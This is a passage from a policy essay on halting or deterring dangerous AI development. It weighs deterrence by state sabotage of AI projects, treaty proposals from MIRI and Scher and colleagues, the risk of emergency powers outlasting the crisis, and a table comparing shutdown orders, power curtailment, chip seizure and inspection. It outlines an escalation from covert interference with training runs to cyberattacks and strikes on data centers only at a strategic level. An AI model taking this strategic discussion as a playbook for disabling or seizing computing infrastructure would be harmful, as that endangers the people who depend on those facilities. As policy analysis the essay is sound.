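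*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a strategy that relies on threats and needs no treaty. It argues that no major power would let a rival gain control of the world through AI, and that each could stop the other by sabotage. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying and covert interference with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks.

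Both plans could start the war they are meant to avoid. A promise among members not to retaliate would not restrain a country outside the treaty. The UN Charter recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and a large training run is not an armed attack, so many governments would see a strike on a data center as aggression. Secrecy adds to the danger because, without trusted inspection, a state could mistake a site running weather simulations for a forbidden project, or strike a site that had already shut down.

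MIRI replies that governments would act anyway once they understood the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that a written threat deters violations better than an unspoken one and gives the coalition a chance to limit the force its members use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly argue that, because the ability to sabotage already exists, rivals should agree on what would provoke sabotage and build data centers far from cities. These answers are reasonable but incomplete. Clear warnings reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but they also make it humiliating for a government to back down.

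The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are mixed. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by March 2026 they were at war with Iran. Neither North Korea nor Iran had nuclear weapons when the pressure began. The United States and China already have them, so a threat to bomb either country's data centers would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. Force could therefore support a treaty between the two powers but not replace one.

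### Powers that outlast the emergency

A halt gives officials tools they could use for other purposes. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering chips in a few places, monitoring their use and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. They propose multilateral control, narrow legal authority and public reporting as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but other readers would have to accept certain surveillance to prevent a danger they consider speculative.

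Abuse and permanence are both reasonable worries. The June order applied to a company that was already suing the government. Emergencies also tend to last. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. It requires a review conference every three years, but every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to loosen a limit in the treaty text. Either the United States or China could therefore keep those limits in place after the other had concluded that AI was safe.

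AI Frontiers makes a different argument, that modest limits now would spare governments much more drastic measures in a crisis. This is plausible because, in other emergencies, frightened legislatures have rarely written careful laws. A law passed in advance could make each order expire after 30 days unless the legislature renewed it, and could bar officials from using monitoring data for any other purpose. A government would give up little by accepting such rules before an emergency, but would have strong reasons to resist them during one.

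### Who pays, and who notices

The political cost of each measure depends partly on who loses money and partly on whether the public can see it happening.

| Measure | Who pays first | What the public notices | What could turn people against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | The developer and its users | A service stops within hours | Hospitals or employers lose a tool they depend on |
| Curtailment | The site's owner and every tenant | Unrelated websites fail, or generators smoke | A blackout in nearby homes |
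| Seizure or sealing | Chip owners, then perhaps taxpayers | Guards at the gates, and trucks if the chips leave | A large compensation bill |
| Inspection | Taxpayers, and companies with secrets to protect | Very little | A leak, or proof that inspectors missed something |

A shutdown order against a single model is the easiest to defend, because the government can name the system and explain what it did, and most users can switch to another. Power cuts also harm people with no connection to AI, although a brief cut at a site with good backup power might go unnoticed outside the building. Sealing chips mostly hurts a few very rich companies at first, which voters may like. But those companies own most of the chips, have excellent lawyers and could pass their losses on through higher prices. If a court later ruled that the seals amounted to taking property, taxpayers would have to pay compensation,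 as Germans did for the nuclear phase-out.

Inspection would take little away from users and would cost less than 1% as much as idling the sites. Its opponents would be companies and security agencies, which can resist effectively without public support. If shutdown orders, power cuts or chip seizures work, voters see a broken service or a closed building, but nothing that proves the danger was real. Inspection largely avoids this problem.
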